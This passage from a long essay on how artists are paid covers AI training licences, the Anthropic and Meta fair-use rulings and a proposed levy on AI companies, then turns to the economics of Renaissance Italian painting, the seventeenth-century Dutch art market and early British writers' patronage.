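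When a record label licenses recordings for AI training, a musician's share depends on a contract that often predates such deals. If the label treats the money as royalties, it may put a singer's share toward the advance she still owes instead of paying her. Session musicians usually have no claim on royalties.

Publishers Weekly reports a survey by ALCS, the British writers' collecting society, of 13,574 of its members. Only 7% of those who knew that their work had trained a model had given permission. About 81% of all respondents would welcome a collective licence, under which a society gives permission for all its members and shares out the fees, and 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out. ALCS would probably administer any such licence for British writers, so it has an interest in the result.

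### Harm to the market

Licences will remain optional in the United States if courts decide that training is fair use. American judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Training on a book could harm its market if the model reproduces the book, if the developer avoids paying a licence fee, or if people use the model to produce thousands of competing books.

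Harm from models reproducing authors' work has played little part in the lawsuits over books. The authors who sued Anthropic did not allege that Claude gave anyone copies of their work. In a similar case against Meta, the court found that Meta's models were unlikely to output much of the plaintiffs' books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

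The argument that unpaid licence fees count as harm risks being circular. Any use of a book could be licensed, so if every unpaid fee counted, almost no copying would be fair. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright does not entitle authors to it. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, also rejected the argument. It may do better in New York, where an appeals court ruled in 1994 that Texaco's scientists should not have photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a way to sell permission. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that a robust market for training licences now exists too. Each deal a publisher or record label signs supports that claim.

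Market dilution is the most disputed kind of harm. The authors told Alsup that AI would produce an explosion of competing books. He assumed they were right but said it made no difference, because copyright does not protect authors from competition. He compared their complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Two days later, Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because a generative model lets people produce countless competing works with very little effort, the Daily Journal reports. AI companies had argued that dilution is not the type of harm the law considers. "But that can't be right," he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Authors Guild. He suggested that the danger was greatest for new writers trying to get noticed and much smaller for famous ones.

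Meta nevertheless won. Chhabria thought Meta's use of the books was so different from their original purpose that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution, as Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*. He said that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", according to Publishers Weekly, and that his ruling did not mean that Meta's training was lawful.

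Authors now have more evidence to offer, including Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that revenue per book fell in most genres as AI-written novels arrived. The stock-image study has a stronger design. Goldberg told Waikar that its results suggest AI images substitute for the human images used to train the models, and that lawyers are using this kind of argument to seek compensation for creators.

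Even with good evidence of dilution, it is hard to show that the copying caused it. A company could train a model only on licensed and out-of-copyright books, and its customers could still flood Amazon with romances. A novelist who sues over the copying of her book would lose the same sales either way. To connect the copying to the loss, she would have to show that models trained without permission write better or cheaper novels than lawfully trained ones. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the plaintiffs' books, though at greater expense.

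Chhabria's approach avoids some of this difficulty by asking what would happen if everyone trained without permission. But it would make an author's rights depend on how well her competitors sell, which is unusual in copyright law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this objection in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), subtitled "Competition Is Not Infringement". Law360's *IP Notebook* describes dilution as an unsettled theory.

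The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein, who is not bound by either California ruling, is hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether he should decide the case without a trial.

### Britain and the European Union

A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the copyright owner has not opted out. Text and data mining is generally taken to include AI training. In November 2025 a Munich court nonetheless ruled against OpenAI because its models could reproduce German song lyrics.

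British law allows text and data mining of copyrighted work without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a rule close to the EU's, and musicians and writers campaigned against it. British courts have not yet decided whether training a model on copyrighted work infringes copyright. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

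### The musicians' strike against records

Without relying on copyright, musicians once made an industry pay for a technology that was replacing them. On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. The union wanted record companies to help the far larger number of musicians who were losing live work to jukeboxes and radio stations that played records. It did not object to recording itself.

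The companies sold what they had in stock and recorded singers without instruments, since most singers did not belong to the union. Decca gave in after about a year, and Columbia and RCA Victor did so in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents for each record sold, depending on its price, and the union used the money to hire musicians for free concerts in places such as parks, schools and hospitals.

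By 1947 the fund received roughly $2 million a year. The union had more than 200,000 members, so an equal split would have given each less than $10. The fund instead paid those who played the concerts and spread the work across the country, so the money bought a few extra engagements for musicians whom record companies would never have hired.

Congress soon barred employers from paying into funds that unions controlled. After a second recording ban in 1948, the musicians' union and the record companies agreed to a new fund run by an independent trustee, which still pays for free concerts. In the 1950s studio musicians in Los Angeles complained that their recordings were paying for concerts by other musicians elsewhere, and in 1958 some of them formed a rival union.

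Artists who want a similar payment from AI companies have less bargaining power. Petrillo could withhold new recordings, which the record companies needed, by almost every professional instrumentalist in the country. Illustrators and novelists have no union that represents so large a share of their profession, and AI companies have already trained models on their existing work.

### What a levy could pay

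Governments could require AI companies to pay for using artists' work, through a statutory licence or a levy. Under a statutory licence, the law lets companies use works without asking, at a price it sets. A levy is a charge on a product, with the proceeds going to creators. West Germany introduced one on tape recorders in 1965 to compensate creators for home copying, and other European countries followed. The Amsterdam copyright scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a levy on generative AI, with the proceeds spent through the social and cultural funds of royalty-collecting societies.

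Either scheme would spare artists from proving in court which model had copied which work, and would also pay people whose work AI companies had obtained lawfully. A statutory licence, however, would remove artists' right to refuse, which most of the writers surveyed by ALCS wanted to keep.

The most common objection to these payments is that there are too many works. A 3% levy on AI sales of $50 billion would raise $1.5 billion a year, the same amount as the one-time Anthropic settlement. The table shows how much each work would receive if the money were split equally.

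| Works sharing $1.5 billion a year | Payment per work |
|---|---|
| The 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement | $3,109 |
| 7 million books | $214 |
| 100 million books, songs and pictures | $15 |
| 500 million, about as many as one large stock-image site offers | $3 |

If a levy paid $15 a year for each of 100 million works, a novelist with five books would receive $75 a year, before any publisher took a share, and a photographer with 2,000 pictures would receive $30,000. An equal payment per work is therefore unfair as well as small, and a levy would need some way of deciding how many photographs equal a novel. Equal payments would also reward people who generate works in bulk. The Anthropic settlement did not have that problem, because its list of books is closed and the company had downloaded every book on it before ChatGPT existed.

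Paying by sales or streams would solve both problems, but most of the money would go to artists who already earn the most. Like the musicians' fund, a levy could also pay artists rather than pay for each work. At $30,000 each, $1.5 billion would support 50,000 artists for a year, but someone would have to choose them.

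## Painters and their patrons in fifteenth-century Italy

In fifteenth-century Italy, merchants, priors and princes decided which painters could earn a living, usually by commissioning one picture at a time. Few painters had a patron who supported them year after year. Most of the best paintings were commissioned, and the buyer and the painter usually put the terms in writing.

### Ghirlandaio's contract

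On 23 October 1485 Domenico Ghirlandaio, one of the leading painters in Florence, agreed to paint an Adoration of the Magi for the church of the Spedale degli Innocenti, the city's foundling hospital. Contracts had no standard form, even within one city, so Baxandall chose this one as among the less unusual (*Pittura ed esperienze sociali nell'Italia del Quattrocento*, 1978, the Italian edition of *Painting and Experience in Fifteenth-Century Italy*).

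Fra Bernardo di Francesco, a member of a religious order, wrote out the terms for the hospital's prior and the painter, Ghirlandaio, and was responsible for judging the result. Ghirlandaio had to follow an agreed drawing on paper, and Fra Bernardo could ask for changes that kept to its composition.

Ghirlandaio paid all the costs, including that of the wooden panel, which the prior had already ordered. The blue had to be ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. Painters made ultramarine from lapis lazuli, an expensive stone from the East, and clients worried about getting a cheaper copper blue that was duller and did not last as well. The florin was Florence's gold coin. In 1447, a junior painter's assistant in Rome earned one a month plus his keep, so an ounce of this blue cost about four months of his wages.

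Ghirlandaio's contract set the price at 115 florins, provided Fra Bernardo thought the painting worth it. Fra Bernardo could ask anyone he liked for a valuation and pay less if he decided it was worth less. No clause let a valuer raise the price. The contract required Ghirlandaio to paint the predella, a strip of small scenes along the bottom, but he was unhappy with the terms, and Fra Bernardo later awarded him another seven florins for it.

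The hospital was to pay Ghirlandaio three florins a month from 1 November, and he had thirty months to finish. The instalments would total 90 florins, so the hospital could hold back the remaining 25 until it had the painting. If he delivered late, he owed a penalty of 15 florins. If the hospital missed its instalments, it owed him the whole balance when he finished, with no added penalty.

Three florins a month could not have kept a workshop going, so Ghirlandaio needed several commissions at once. In the same year he signed another contract, with Giovanni Tornabuoni, to fresco the choir of the church of Santa Maria Novella.

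Some painters received more than a quarter of their fee at the start. In 1445 Piero della Francesca agreed to paint an altarpiece for 150 florins, of which he could have 50 immediately. For ten years he had to repair any defects in the wood or his own work at his own expense. In 1478 Matteo di Giovanni got 25 of his 90 florins on signing a contract with two bakers in Siena. An embroiderer guaranteed that the bakers would pay, according to a translation published by the State University of New York at Oneonta.

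Work could stop when a painter received too little money in advance. In July 1457 Filippo Lippi wrote to Giovanni de' Medici, who had ordered a triptych as a gift for the king of Naples. Lippi had estimated his expenses at 30 florins and received 14. He had run out of gold, could not pay anyone to apply it, and had done nothing for three days. Nelson and Zeckhauser, in *Risks in Renaissance Art*, count late payment and non-payment among the normal risks of a painter's trade.

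### Mantegna's salary

Andrea Mantegna had the kind of patron people usually imagine. In April 1458 Lodovico Gonzaga, the marquis of Mantua, offered him 15 ducats a month, lodging for his family, enough grain to feed six people, and firewood. A ducat contained as much gold as a florin, so the money alone came to 180 florins a year. Mantegna hesitated for some time, then worked for the family from 1460 until he died in 1506.

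In return, the Gonzagas could ask for almost anything. Besides frescoes and panels, they wanted drawings of a pair of guinea fowl for a tapestry and a design for a flask. A cardinal in the family asked Mantegna to look at ancient bronzes with him. Mantegna could sometimes refuse. When the duke of Milan sent designs for him to copy, he answered that it was work for a miniaturist. He also took occasional fees from other clients, but the family came first. In 1484 the Prefect of Rome asked for a picture, and a Gonzaga bishop replied that the painter was fully occupied with a hall in one of the palaces, according to the biography *Andrea Mantegna*.

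Lodovico loved building, was often short of money and did not always pay Mantegna's salary. By December 1463 he was four months behind, according to *Life in Mantua*, a chapter of another biography. In May 1478 Mantegna wrote to remind him of a property worth 800 ducats, more than four years' pay, which Lodovico had promised him five years earlier. The letter is translated on the website Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, in *Mantegna complains to Lodovico Gonzaga*, and the site's editors recommend some scepticism because Mantegna was known for being prickly. The economist Federico Etro also thinks that Mantegna complained of poverty for strategic reasons. Mantegna had, however, moved his family to Mantua to work for a single patron.

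Baxandall considers this arrangement unusual among the great painters of the century. Even those who worked for princes were more likely to be paid for each work than to receive a salary.

### What patrons wanted

Giovanni Rucellai, a Florentine merchant, owned pictures by Lippi, Uccello and several other well-known painters. He wrote that spending money on churches and palaces gave him great satisfaction because it honoured God and the city and preserved his own memory. He enjoyed spending money even more than making it. Baxandall adds that Rucellai had grown rich by lending at interest, which was close to the sin of usury, so beautifying a church was also a way of paying something back.

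A painting was a cheap way to do all this, since bells, marble floors and brocade hangings cost more. But the right to decorate a chapel could itself be expensive. Filippo Strozzi paid the equivalent of 208 gold florins in 1486 for the rights to one in Santa Maria Novella, according to Duits's *The Cost of Furnishing a Family Chapel*. Everyone who came to the church would see what a family had paid for, and other families would want to match it, so a patron with these motives had little use for a cheap substitute.

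Historians disagree about how much patrons controlled the picture itself. Baxandall thought that painting was still too important to leave to the painters. Gilbert (1998), in *What Did the Renaissance Patron Buy?*, points out that most contracts fix the pigments, the size and the delivery date but give the subject only as a short title. When Sassetta made an altarpiece for some Franciscan friars in 1439, they gave him a list of 41 saints but let him arrange the angels around the Virgin as he thought best and, apparently, choose the scenes of Christ's Passion. Ghirlandaio's contract was stricter, since he had to keep to the agreed drawing, but he had presumably made it himself.

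### Paying for the master's hand

Early in the century, patrons displayed their wealth through costly materials. In 1408 Gherardo Starnina agreed to use ultramarine at two florins an ounce for the Virgin and at one florin for the rest of a set of frescoes. Baxandall found nothing like this in the second half of the century. Clients still insisted on good blue, but they emphasized it less in their contracts and shifted gold from the picture to the frame. He connects this with a wider change in taste, in which rich men also gave up gilded cloth for black.

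Patrons spent more on skill and less on gold. Some asked for landscape backgrounds where earlier painters had used gold, as Pinturicchio's clients in Perugia did in 1495. Others sought skill more directly by requiring the master to do the painting himself. Piero della Francesca's contract of 1445 forbade any other painter to touch the panel. At Orvieto in 1499, Luca Signorelli had to paint all the figures on the vaults himself, especially the faces and everything from the waist up. He also had to mix the colours and be present whenever anyone else was painting.

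Materials still cost a lot. In 1485, when Botticelli was at the height of his career, Giovanni de' Bardi paid him 75 florins for an altarpiece. Bardi's accounts listed two florins for blue, 38 for gold and gilding, and 35 for "his brush", so Botticelli's skill accounted for less than half of the bill.

Some patrons cared even less about skill. Borso d'Este, the ruler of Ferrara, paid the painters who frescoed a hall in his Schifanoia palace ten bolognini (small silver coins) per square foot. A painter who covered 100 square feet got 1,000 bolognini whether he took twenty days or forty, so spending the extra twenty days on careful work halved his daily pay. He lost more if he used expensive colours.

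On 25 March 1470 one of the painters, Francesco del Cossa, wrote to Borso to protest his pay. He had painted three sections of the hall, almost entirely in true fresco, which he said every master knew to be the superior method, and had added gold and good colours. He wrote that he was beginning to make a name for himself and that it grieved him to be treated like the sorriest apprentice in Ferrara. He wanted valuers to set the price. He expected Borso to object that the other painters would then ask for the same, and suggested telling them that the valuers had decided it. Failing that, he would accept something extra as a gift.

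The critic Conway Morris writes that Borso refused curtly. According to Museo Thyssen-Bornemisza's *Francesco del Cossa*, Cossa left because of the poor pay and spent the rest of his life in Bologna. He had no contractual right to a valuation, but he could move to another city for work, which Mantegna could not easily do.

### Guilds and workshops

A painter normally trained for several years in a master's workshop and then paid to join a guild, which regulated a trade in its town. Florentine painters belonged to the guild of physicians and pharmacists. Guilds controlled apprenticeship and entry, but Etro (2018), in *The Economics of Renaissance Art*, found no evidence that they set prices. Doing so would have been difficult because painters travelled to paint frescoes in distant churches and sent altarpieces to other towns.

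The master signed the contract and got the credit, but he seldom did all the work. Assistants learned to imitate his style so closely that art historians still argue over who painted what. The papal accounts for 1447, when Fra Angelico was painting a chapel in Rome, record what each member of his team earned. The table gives the annual rates, excluding the painters' keep.

| Painter | Florins a year | Share of the wages |
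|---|---|---|
| Fra Angelico | 200 | 65% |
| Benozzo Gozzoli | 84 | 27% |
| Giovanni della Checa | 12 | 4% |
| Jacomo da Poli | 12 | 4% |

Gozzoli became a well-known master. Few people apart from specialists have heard of the other two, although Giovanni's pay doubled when the team moved to Orvieto later that year.

The hospital's contract required Ghirlandaio to paint the panel entirely by himself, but he also had a whole choir to fresco, so he must have relied on assistants for much of his output. In about 1490 an agent of the duke of Milan compared four leading painters in Florence and recommended Ghirlandaio as a quick worker who produced a great deal. Masters usually had to cover the cost of assistants from the price they were paid. Cardinal Carafa was more generous to Filippino Lippi, Filippo's son. He paid Filippino 2,000 ducats for frescoes in Rome and paid separately for the assistants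 and the ultramarine.

The price of an altarpiece also covered the work of other craftsmen. In 31 contracts that the art historian Michelle O'Malley analysed, woodwork typically accounted for 15% to 30% of the total price, with a median of 18% for altarpieces with a single large panel, such as Ghirlandaio's. At that rate, the carpentry would have cost him about 21 of his 115 florins, in addition to what he spent on gold and blue pigment.

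### What determined the price

Etro collected the prices of 300 Italian paintings from 1285 to 1550. The median for the fifteenth century was 61 florins, so Ghirlandaio's altarpiece cost nearly twice as much as a typical work in the sample. The mean was higher, at 121 florins, because a few commissions, such as Carafa's, cost far more than the rest.

Etro then used 248 of the works to estimate how much each feature added to the price. Size, the number of figures, the technique and the date explain about half of the variation in price. In a picture with few figures, each extra one raised the price by up to 20%. He argues that a patron could not easily write "good quality" into a contract but could count the figures, and that the master usually painted these himself. Frescoes cost about 69% less than other paintings of the same size with the same number of figures, probably because painters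 could finish them faster.

Prices also depended on the painter's reputation, which Etro measured by the number of lines Giorgio Vasari gave each painter in his *Lives* of 1568. After allowing for Vasari's bias towards his fellow Florentines, Etro estimates that twice as many lines was associated with a price 10% higher for Florentine painters and 48% higher for others. Prices also rose with age until a painter's early forties and then fell. He concludes that painters worked in a competitive market, much like other producers.

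O'Malley argues that prices depended on social relationships and on patrons' wish to look magnificent, and could not generally be predicted from a painting's size or number of figures. Etro's estimates show that these features did affect prices on average, but the price of any single painting could still have depended largely on the factors O'Malley describes. Vasari is also a difficult source because he wrote after nearly all of these painters had died and may have given more space to those whose high prices and important clients had made them famous.

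Etro also compares what different painters charged for similar work. Raphael, who worked in the early sixteenth century, charged about 4.7 times as much as painters who appear only once in the data. Neri di Bicci, a prolific Florentine who in 1454 agreed to paint an altarpiece like one he had made the year before, charged about 0.4 times as much as those painters. Ghirlandaio's prices were almost exactly average. The estimates for individual painters are rough.

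Painters as a group gained relative to unskilled labourers. Etro measured prices by the amount of unskilled labour they could buy, and by that measure a painter of given talent could charge about three times as much in the 1480s as in the 1420s. He suggests that better rewards encouraged innovation. But exact perspective dates from the 1410s and 1420s, when prices were at their lowest.

Comparing painters with other skilled craftsmen is harder, since Etro's figures are prices for works, and few records show how many works a painter sold in a year. Antonino, the archbishop of Florence, argued that better goldsmiths deserved more by citing painting, where a great master could ask two or three times as much as a crude one for a similar figure. The rare annual salaries, such as Fra Angelico's 200 florins and Mantegna's 180 ducats, went to stars, so they are little help in comparing how an ordinary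 painter and an ordinary goldsmith lived.

### Painters without contracts

Several hundred agreements between painters and patrons survive, mostly for paintings that no longer exist. Half of the prices in Etro's data come from famous commissions and the rest from books about individual artists, so painters whom later scholars admired are heavily over-represented. Almost all the works in the data hung in churches or public buildings, because very few prices survive for pictures that people bought for their homes.

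The contracts are also little help in estimating how many painters there were. Etro cites an estimate of 0.8 artists per thousand inhabitants of Florence in the early 1470s, or about 32 in a city of 40,000. Bruges had 1.4 per thousand at the same time.

Painters also sold work that nobody had ordered. Baxandall mentions ordinary Madonnas and painted wedding chests, which less sought-after artists made when commissions were scarce. Merchants were dealing in small devotional pictures by 1372, when Francesco Datini wrote from Avignon to Florence for Madonnas at 5.5 to 6.5 florins each. A painter would have had to sell about ten of these to match the income from one typical commission in Etro's fifteenth-century sample. Italian painters made such pictures mainly to fill slack periods, whereas many Dutch painters of the seventeenth century made a living from them.

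## The open market for paintings in the Dutch Republic

Painters in the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic could expect few of the large commissions that Italian painters had lived on. Protestant churches ordered few paintings, and the court in The Hague was small. In the Southern Netherlands, which stayed Catholic, Rubens and Van Dyck still had many commissions from the church, nobility and court (Korthals Altes, 2024).

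Dutch painters sold mainly to merchants, shopkeepers and craftsmen. In 1640 the English traveller Peter Mundy saw pictures even in the workshops of butchers, smiths and cobblers (Sluijter 2009, *On Brabant Rubbish, Economic Competition, Artistic Rivalry*). In a sample of 60 households in The Hague, noble families owned an average of 25 portraits and 17 other paintings, while well-to-do middle-class families owned 3 portraits and 29 others. Portraits are nearly always commissioned, but painters could sell a landscape to any buyer. People bought landscapes at painters' workshops, dealers' shops, fairs and auctions, or won them in lotteries.

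### Cheap pictures from Antwerp

Sluijter traces this mass market to a wave of imports. In 1608 outsiders began selling large numbers of cheap Antwerp paintings in Dutch towns. At some Amsterdam auctions in those years, most pictures sold for between half a guilder and ten guilders. Amsterdam's painters complained to the city council that the whole country would soon fill up with "rubbish and inferior apprentices' work".

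Amsterdam and Leiden barred outsiders from selling pictures without the burgomasters' permission, and painters in Gouda, Rotterdam, Delft and Utrecht sought new or stricter guild rules. Some sellers got round the bans by giving their paintings to an Amsterdammer as security for a debt they pretended they could not pay. The Amsterdammer then auctioned the paintings. In 1617 the authorities limited sales of foreign pictures to the annual markets.

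The guilds could do little about competition from new local painters. Haarlem had 17 painters in 1605 and 90 in 1635. The later figure is about 2.1 for every thousand inhabitants, more than twice the estimate for fifteenth-century Florence. Sluijter argues that the imports caused much of this growth. Immigrants from the south, who were used to having paintings at home, bought the Antwerp pictures, and their Dutch neighbours copied the habit. Young painters, many of them immigrants' children, then offered better pictures of the same kind for not much more money. Local production therefore rose after the cheap imports arrived, whereas artists on the stock-image site made fewer pictures after AI images appeared there. The timing fits Sluijter's explanation, but a truce with Spain began in 1609, and peace and rising incomes would also have helped sales.

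### Counting painters and pictures

The best-known figures for this market come from John Michael Montias and the historian Ad van der Woude, who both contributed to Freedberg and de Vries's *Art in History/History in Art* (1991). Montias was an economist by training, and his 1982 book on Delft revived research on the art trade, according to Honig (2023).

Montias estimated that the Republic had 712 master painters in about 1650. He counted 280 in the guild lists of six towns and assumed that other towns had as many painters per inhabitant. This probably overestimates the number in towns with little art trade, but the lists omit painters who never became masters or joined a guild.

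De Vries reached a similar figure, 591 painters active in 1660, by a method that zoologists use to count geese. He compared painters whose work hangs in Dutch museums with painters named in Amsterdam probate inventories, the lists of goods that notaries drew up after a death. Museums had work by about four in five of the inventory painters born between 1620 and 1639. If museums had also missed one in five of all painters of that generation, the 407 whose work they held implied a total of about 520. He thought the true figure for 1660 was somewhat higher because many cheap pictures carried no name.

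Van der Woude also used inventories to estimate the number of pictures. In early eighteenth-century Delft, the richest households owned 53 paintings on average and the poorest seven. He applied these figures to the whole province of Holland from 1580 to 1800.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Households, if each lasted 20 years | 2.16 million |
| Paintings on their walls, at Delft's rates | 24.8 million |
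| After an allowance for the poorer countryside | 18 million |
| New paintings, if half the old ones survived each 20 years | 8.9 million |
| Including exports | up to 10 million |

As a check, he estimated that Holland had about 5,000 painters over the whole period. If each worked for 25 years and finished one and a half pictures a week, they made 9.4 million. But he assumed that painters lived well, because he got the weekly rate by calculating how many pictures a painter had to sell to earn twice a carpenter's wage of nine guilders a week.

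Bakker (2011) reports in *Crisis?* that Biemans (2007) put the number of paintings made in the seventeenth century at no more than a million. That seems low. Van der Woude's figures imply that Holland had about 3,200 painters before 1700. If they made a million pictures between them, each made about one a month. At 15 guilders a picture, a painter would have taken in less than 200 guilders a year, and even at twice that price he would have made less than a carpenter, who earned 450. Yet Montias found from tax payments, house prices and gifts to charity that most Delft masters were about as well off as apothecaries and notaries. Either Holland had far fewer painters than Van der Woude thought, or they made more than a million pictures.

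Evidence of prices comes mostly from inventories. In a set of Amsterdam inventories, mainly from the 1660s and 1670s, 1,127 anonymous paintings had a median value of 5 guilders, and 603 paintings by named artists had a median of 32. A labourer earned about 1.10 guilders a day, so the typical anonymous painting was worth less than a week's pay. The inventories valued paintings as second-hand goods, and buyers probably paid painters more for new work. Boers-Goosens adds that the inventory descriptions are often too vague to explain why two works by the same master differ in price.

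### Montias's cost argument

Montias thought a change in painting technique had made pictures affordable. Around 1600 most landscape painters painted every leaf and rock in detail, often in several layers that each had to dry before the next. From about 1615 Esaias van de Velde and Jan Porcellis began to work with a few colours and thin paint, and Jan van Goyen took the method furthest. He covered the panel loosely in light and dark brownish tones, then added farmhouses, boats and figures while the paint was still wet. Earth colours were the cheapest pigments, but most of the saving was in labour.

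Montias (1990), in *The influence of economic factors on style*, distinguishes process innovations, which make an existing product cheaper, from product innovations, which create a new one. The two are hard to separate in painting, because a faster method changes how the picture looks. Earlier shortcuts, such as ready-made patterns, had produced cheaper versions of expensive pictures. The new landscapes were both cheap and fashionable, and rich collectors bought them too.

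Labour was the main cost of a painting, and new painters could enter the trade, so Montias expected competition to lower prices as painters spent less time on each work. Suppose a painter needs 18 guilders a week to live decently. He must charge at least 72 guilders plus materials for a detailed landscape that takes four weeks, but he can sell a loosely painted one that takes a week for little more than 18. A rival who still works slowly must then find a buyer who insists on detail. Van Goyen's imitators had to paint quickly because nobody would pay them more. Montias concluded that buyers got most of the benefit, especially those who could previously afford only copies.

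There is good evidence that these painters worked fast. In 1615 Porcellis agreed to deliver forty seascapes to a dealer in twenty weeks. A better-known story, that Van Goyen, Porcellis and François Knibbergen competed to paint the best picture in a day, comes from a book published in 1678, when all three were dead. The evidence on prices is weaker. Montias reports that the new landscapes typically sold for 15 to 30 guilders and the older, detailed kind for 70 to 100, but different artists painted the two kinds, and their reputations also affected prices.

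Comparing works by one artist removes that problem, and it shows that prices roughly followed the hours worked. In 1651 The Hague paid Van Goyen 650 guilders for a view of the city more than four and a half metres wide. Sluijter (2021), in *Jan van Goyen*, estimates that it took him over ten times as long as even a substantial ordinary picture. Gerrit Dou, a Leiden painter famous for minute detail, asked 300 to 1,000 guilders for his elaborate scenes, but his quickly painted heads were worth about as much as an ordinary Van Goyen.

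Sluijter disputes Montias's view that the innovators gained little. If Van Goyen sold two pictures a week at 20 to 40 guilders, he took in at least 2,000 guilders a year, and Sluijter thinks he earned about as much as Dou. Van Goyen's name raised the price of a picture. At an auction in The Hague in 1647, 23 of his originals averaged 18.6 guilders, while 11 copies after him averaged 2.9. A copyist who sold two pictures a week at 2.9 guilders each would have earned less than a labourer. In a petition of 1642, Haarlem painters distinguished "ordinary painters" from "extraordinary masters", and the ordinary ones often worked for dealers who sold their pictures without the painter's name.

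Buyers gained, as did a few painters with recognisable names, while anonymous painters competed on speed and earned very little. Dutch painters probably did not invent the faster technique. Cornelis Molenaer, a painter in sixteenth-century Antwerp, could reportedly finish a large landscape in a day if someone had prepared the panel. Dutch painters seem to have adopted the technique when demand for cheap pictures was already growing.

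### Specialists

Painters could choose their subjects but had to choose ones that sold, and many became specialists. Aert van der Neer painted moonlit landscapes, Quirijn Brekelenkam tailors and cobblers, and Frans Post views of Brazil. A painter who repeats one subject gets faster at it, and buyers learn to recognise his work. Montias notes that even barely literate valuers could identify the work of some of these specialists. Few people want more than one or two moonlit landscapes, so a single town or patron could hardly have supported a painter who specialised in them.

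With so many styles on sale, a guild could not easily say what a competent painting was. Delft required a test piece from glassmakers and decorators who wanted to become masters, but not from artists. Montias suggests that the masters could no longer agree on a standard and left buyers to judge the paintings. Some painters failed, including Joris van Lier, a Delft flower painter who needed a more successful colleague to retouch his pictures and eventually became a tax collector.

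An open market also let a painter decide how much to produce. Van Goyen painted much less in the late 1630s, when he was busy building houses, and much more in the 1640s, when property deals had left him in debt. A painter with a single commission could not have raised his income by painting more.

### The collapse

France, England and two German prince-bishops attacked the Republic in 1672. According to Bakker, the picture market collapsed along with the economy, and only the most expensive part of the market recovered. But the decline had begun earlier. De Vries estimates that the number of active painters fell from about 590 in 1660 to about 370 in 1680 and 150 in 1700, and far fewer young people were entering the trade by the 1660s.

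Lost income alone cannot explain such a fall. Montias found that Delft households with 1% more wealth owned art worth about 1.2% more. If that held over time, households that became a fifth poorer would want about a quarter less art, but the number of painters fell by three-quarters.

Much of the rest may be due to how long paintings last. Suppose a town's households own 5,000 paintings, half of which disappear every twenty years, as Van der Woude assumed. If the households want 10,000, painters can sell 7,500 over the next twenty years. In the following twenty years 5,000 survive, so painters sell only 5,000, although nobody has become poorer or lost interest in art. If a war then reduces the number people want to 7,500, painters sell 2,500 in the next twenty years. Their sales have fallen by two-thirds from the peak, while the number of paintings owned has fallen by a quarter.

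Amsterdam collections fit this explanation. Living or recently dead artists had made nearly two-thirds of the attributed pictures in inventories of the 1630s, over 40% in the 1670s and only 14% in the 1680s. Brown landscapes also went out of fashion, and prices for Van Goyen's work fell sharply after 1660.

Some painters turned to decorative work for rich families, who were ordering painted wall hangings and ceilings. In Leiden, the number of decorative painters rose about as fast as the number of artists fell. Bakker thinks many artists chose this work deliberately, but the guild records he uses can't show whether it paid better than selling pictures had.

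### Vermeer's debts

Johannes Vermeer of Delft probably finished only about two major pictures a year. Slow painters took the greatest risk on the open market, because one unsold picture could represent months of work. The most successful arranged something close to patronage. One collector paid Dou a yearly sum for the right to see his new pictures first. Vermeer relied on Pieter van Ruijven and his wife, Maria de Knuijt, who bought nearly half of his mature work. Van Ruijven also lent him 200 guilders in the late 1650s, according to a deed described by Google Arts & Culture.

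Montias says painters of this kind charged at least about 300 guilders a picture. At that price, Vermeer would have earned 600 guilders a year from two pictures, only a third more than a carpenter, and he had eleven children to support. He also dealt in other artists' paintings, a business he took over when his father died in 1652, according to The Leiden Collection's *Johannes Vermeer*. In a slump, a painter who also deals is left with other people's unsold pictures as well as his own. Essential Vermeer's *Last Five Years* attributes his financial strain mainly to the war and the cost of his growing family. He borrowed 1,000 guilders in Amsterdam in 1675 and died that December, aged 43.

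Vermeer's widow, Catharina Bolnes, gave a baker two of his paintings to settle a debt of 617 guilders. In September 1676 the Delft magistrates put Anthoni van Leeuwenhoek in charge of the estate, and he consistently took the creditors' side, according to *Today in Delft 340 years ago* (Schwartz, 2016). The following February he recovered 26 paintings worth 340 guilders, according to Lens on Leeuwenhoek, a website that transcribes the court records. They averaged about 13 guilders each, so they were probably other painters' work from Vermeer's stock. Montias suspected that the family had put some of its best possessions out of the creditors' reach, so the household inventory may make the family look poorer than it was.

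Unlike Ghirlandaio and Mantegna, Vermeer had no agreed price or salary, and Van Ruijven could stop buying at any time. Depending on one household may also have lost him buyers elsewhere, because few of his pictures circulated. Montias had found no Vermeers in private Amsterdam inventories.

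## British writers from dedications to copyright

Few British writers lived on sales before the eighteenth century, even though a printed book, unlike a Vermeer painting, can sell thousands of copies. London booksellers, who were also publishers then, usually owned the right to print a book and paid the writer once for the manuscript. If the book sold well, the bookseller kept most of the profit, so many writers also looked for patrons.

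### Dedications, places and pensions

A writer could dedicate a book to a nobleman with a page or two of lavish praise and hope for a gift of money. Rich families employed writers as secretaries, tutors or chaplains. Clergymen hoped for a church living, a parish post that usually paid an income for life. Ministers gave writers government jobs, and the Crown gave some of them pensions. Jonathan Swift worked for years as secretary to Sir William Temple, a retired diplomat, and later became dean of a Dublin cathedral.

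A writer could not enforce a patron's hints of reward. Alexander Pope told a story about the playwright Nicholas Rowe, whom the minister Robert Harley advised to learn Spanish. Rowe studied for months, expecting a diplomatic post, but Harley only told him that he envied him the pleasure of reading *Don Quixote* in the original.

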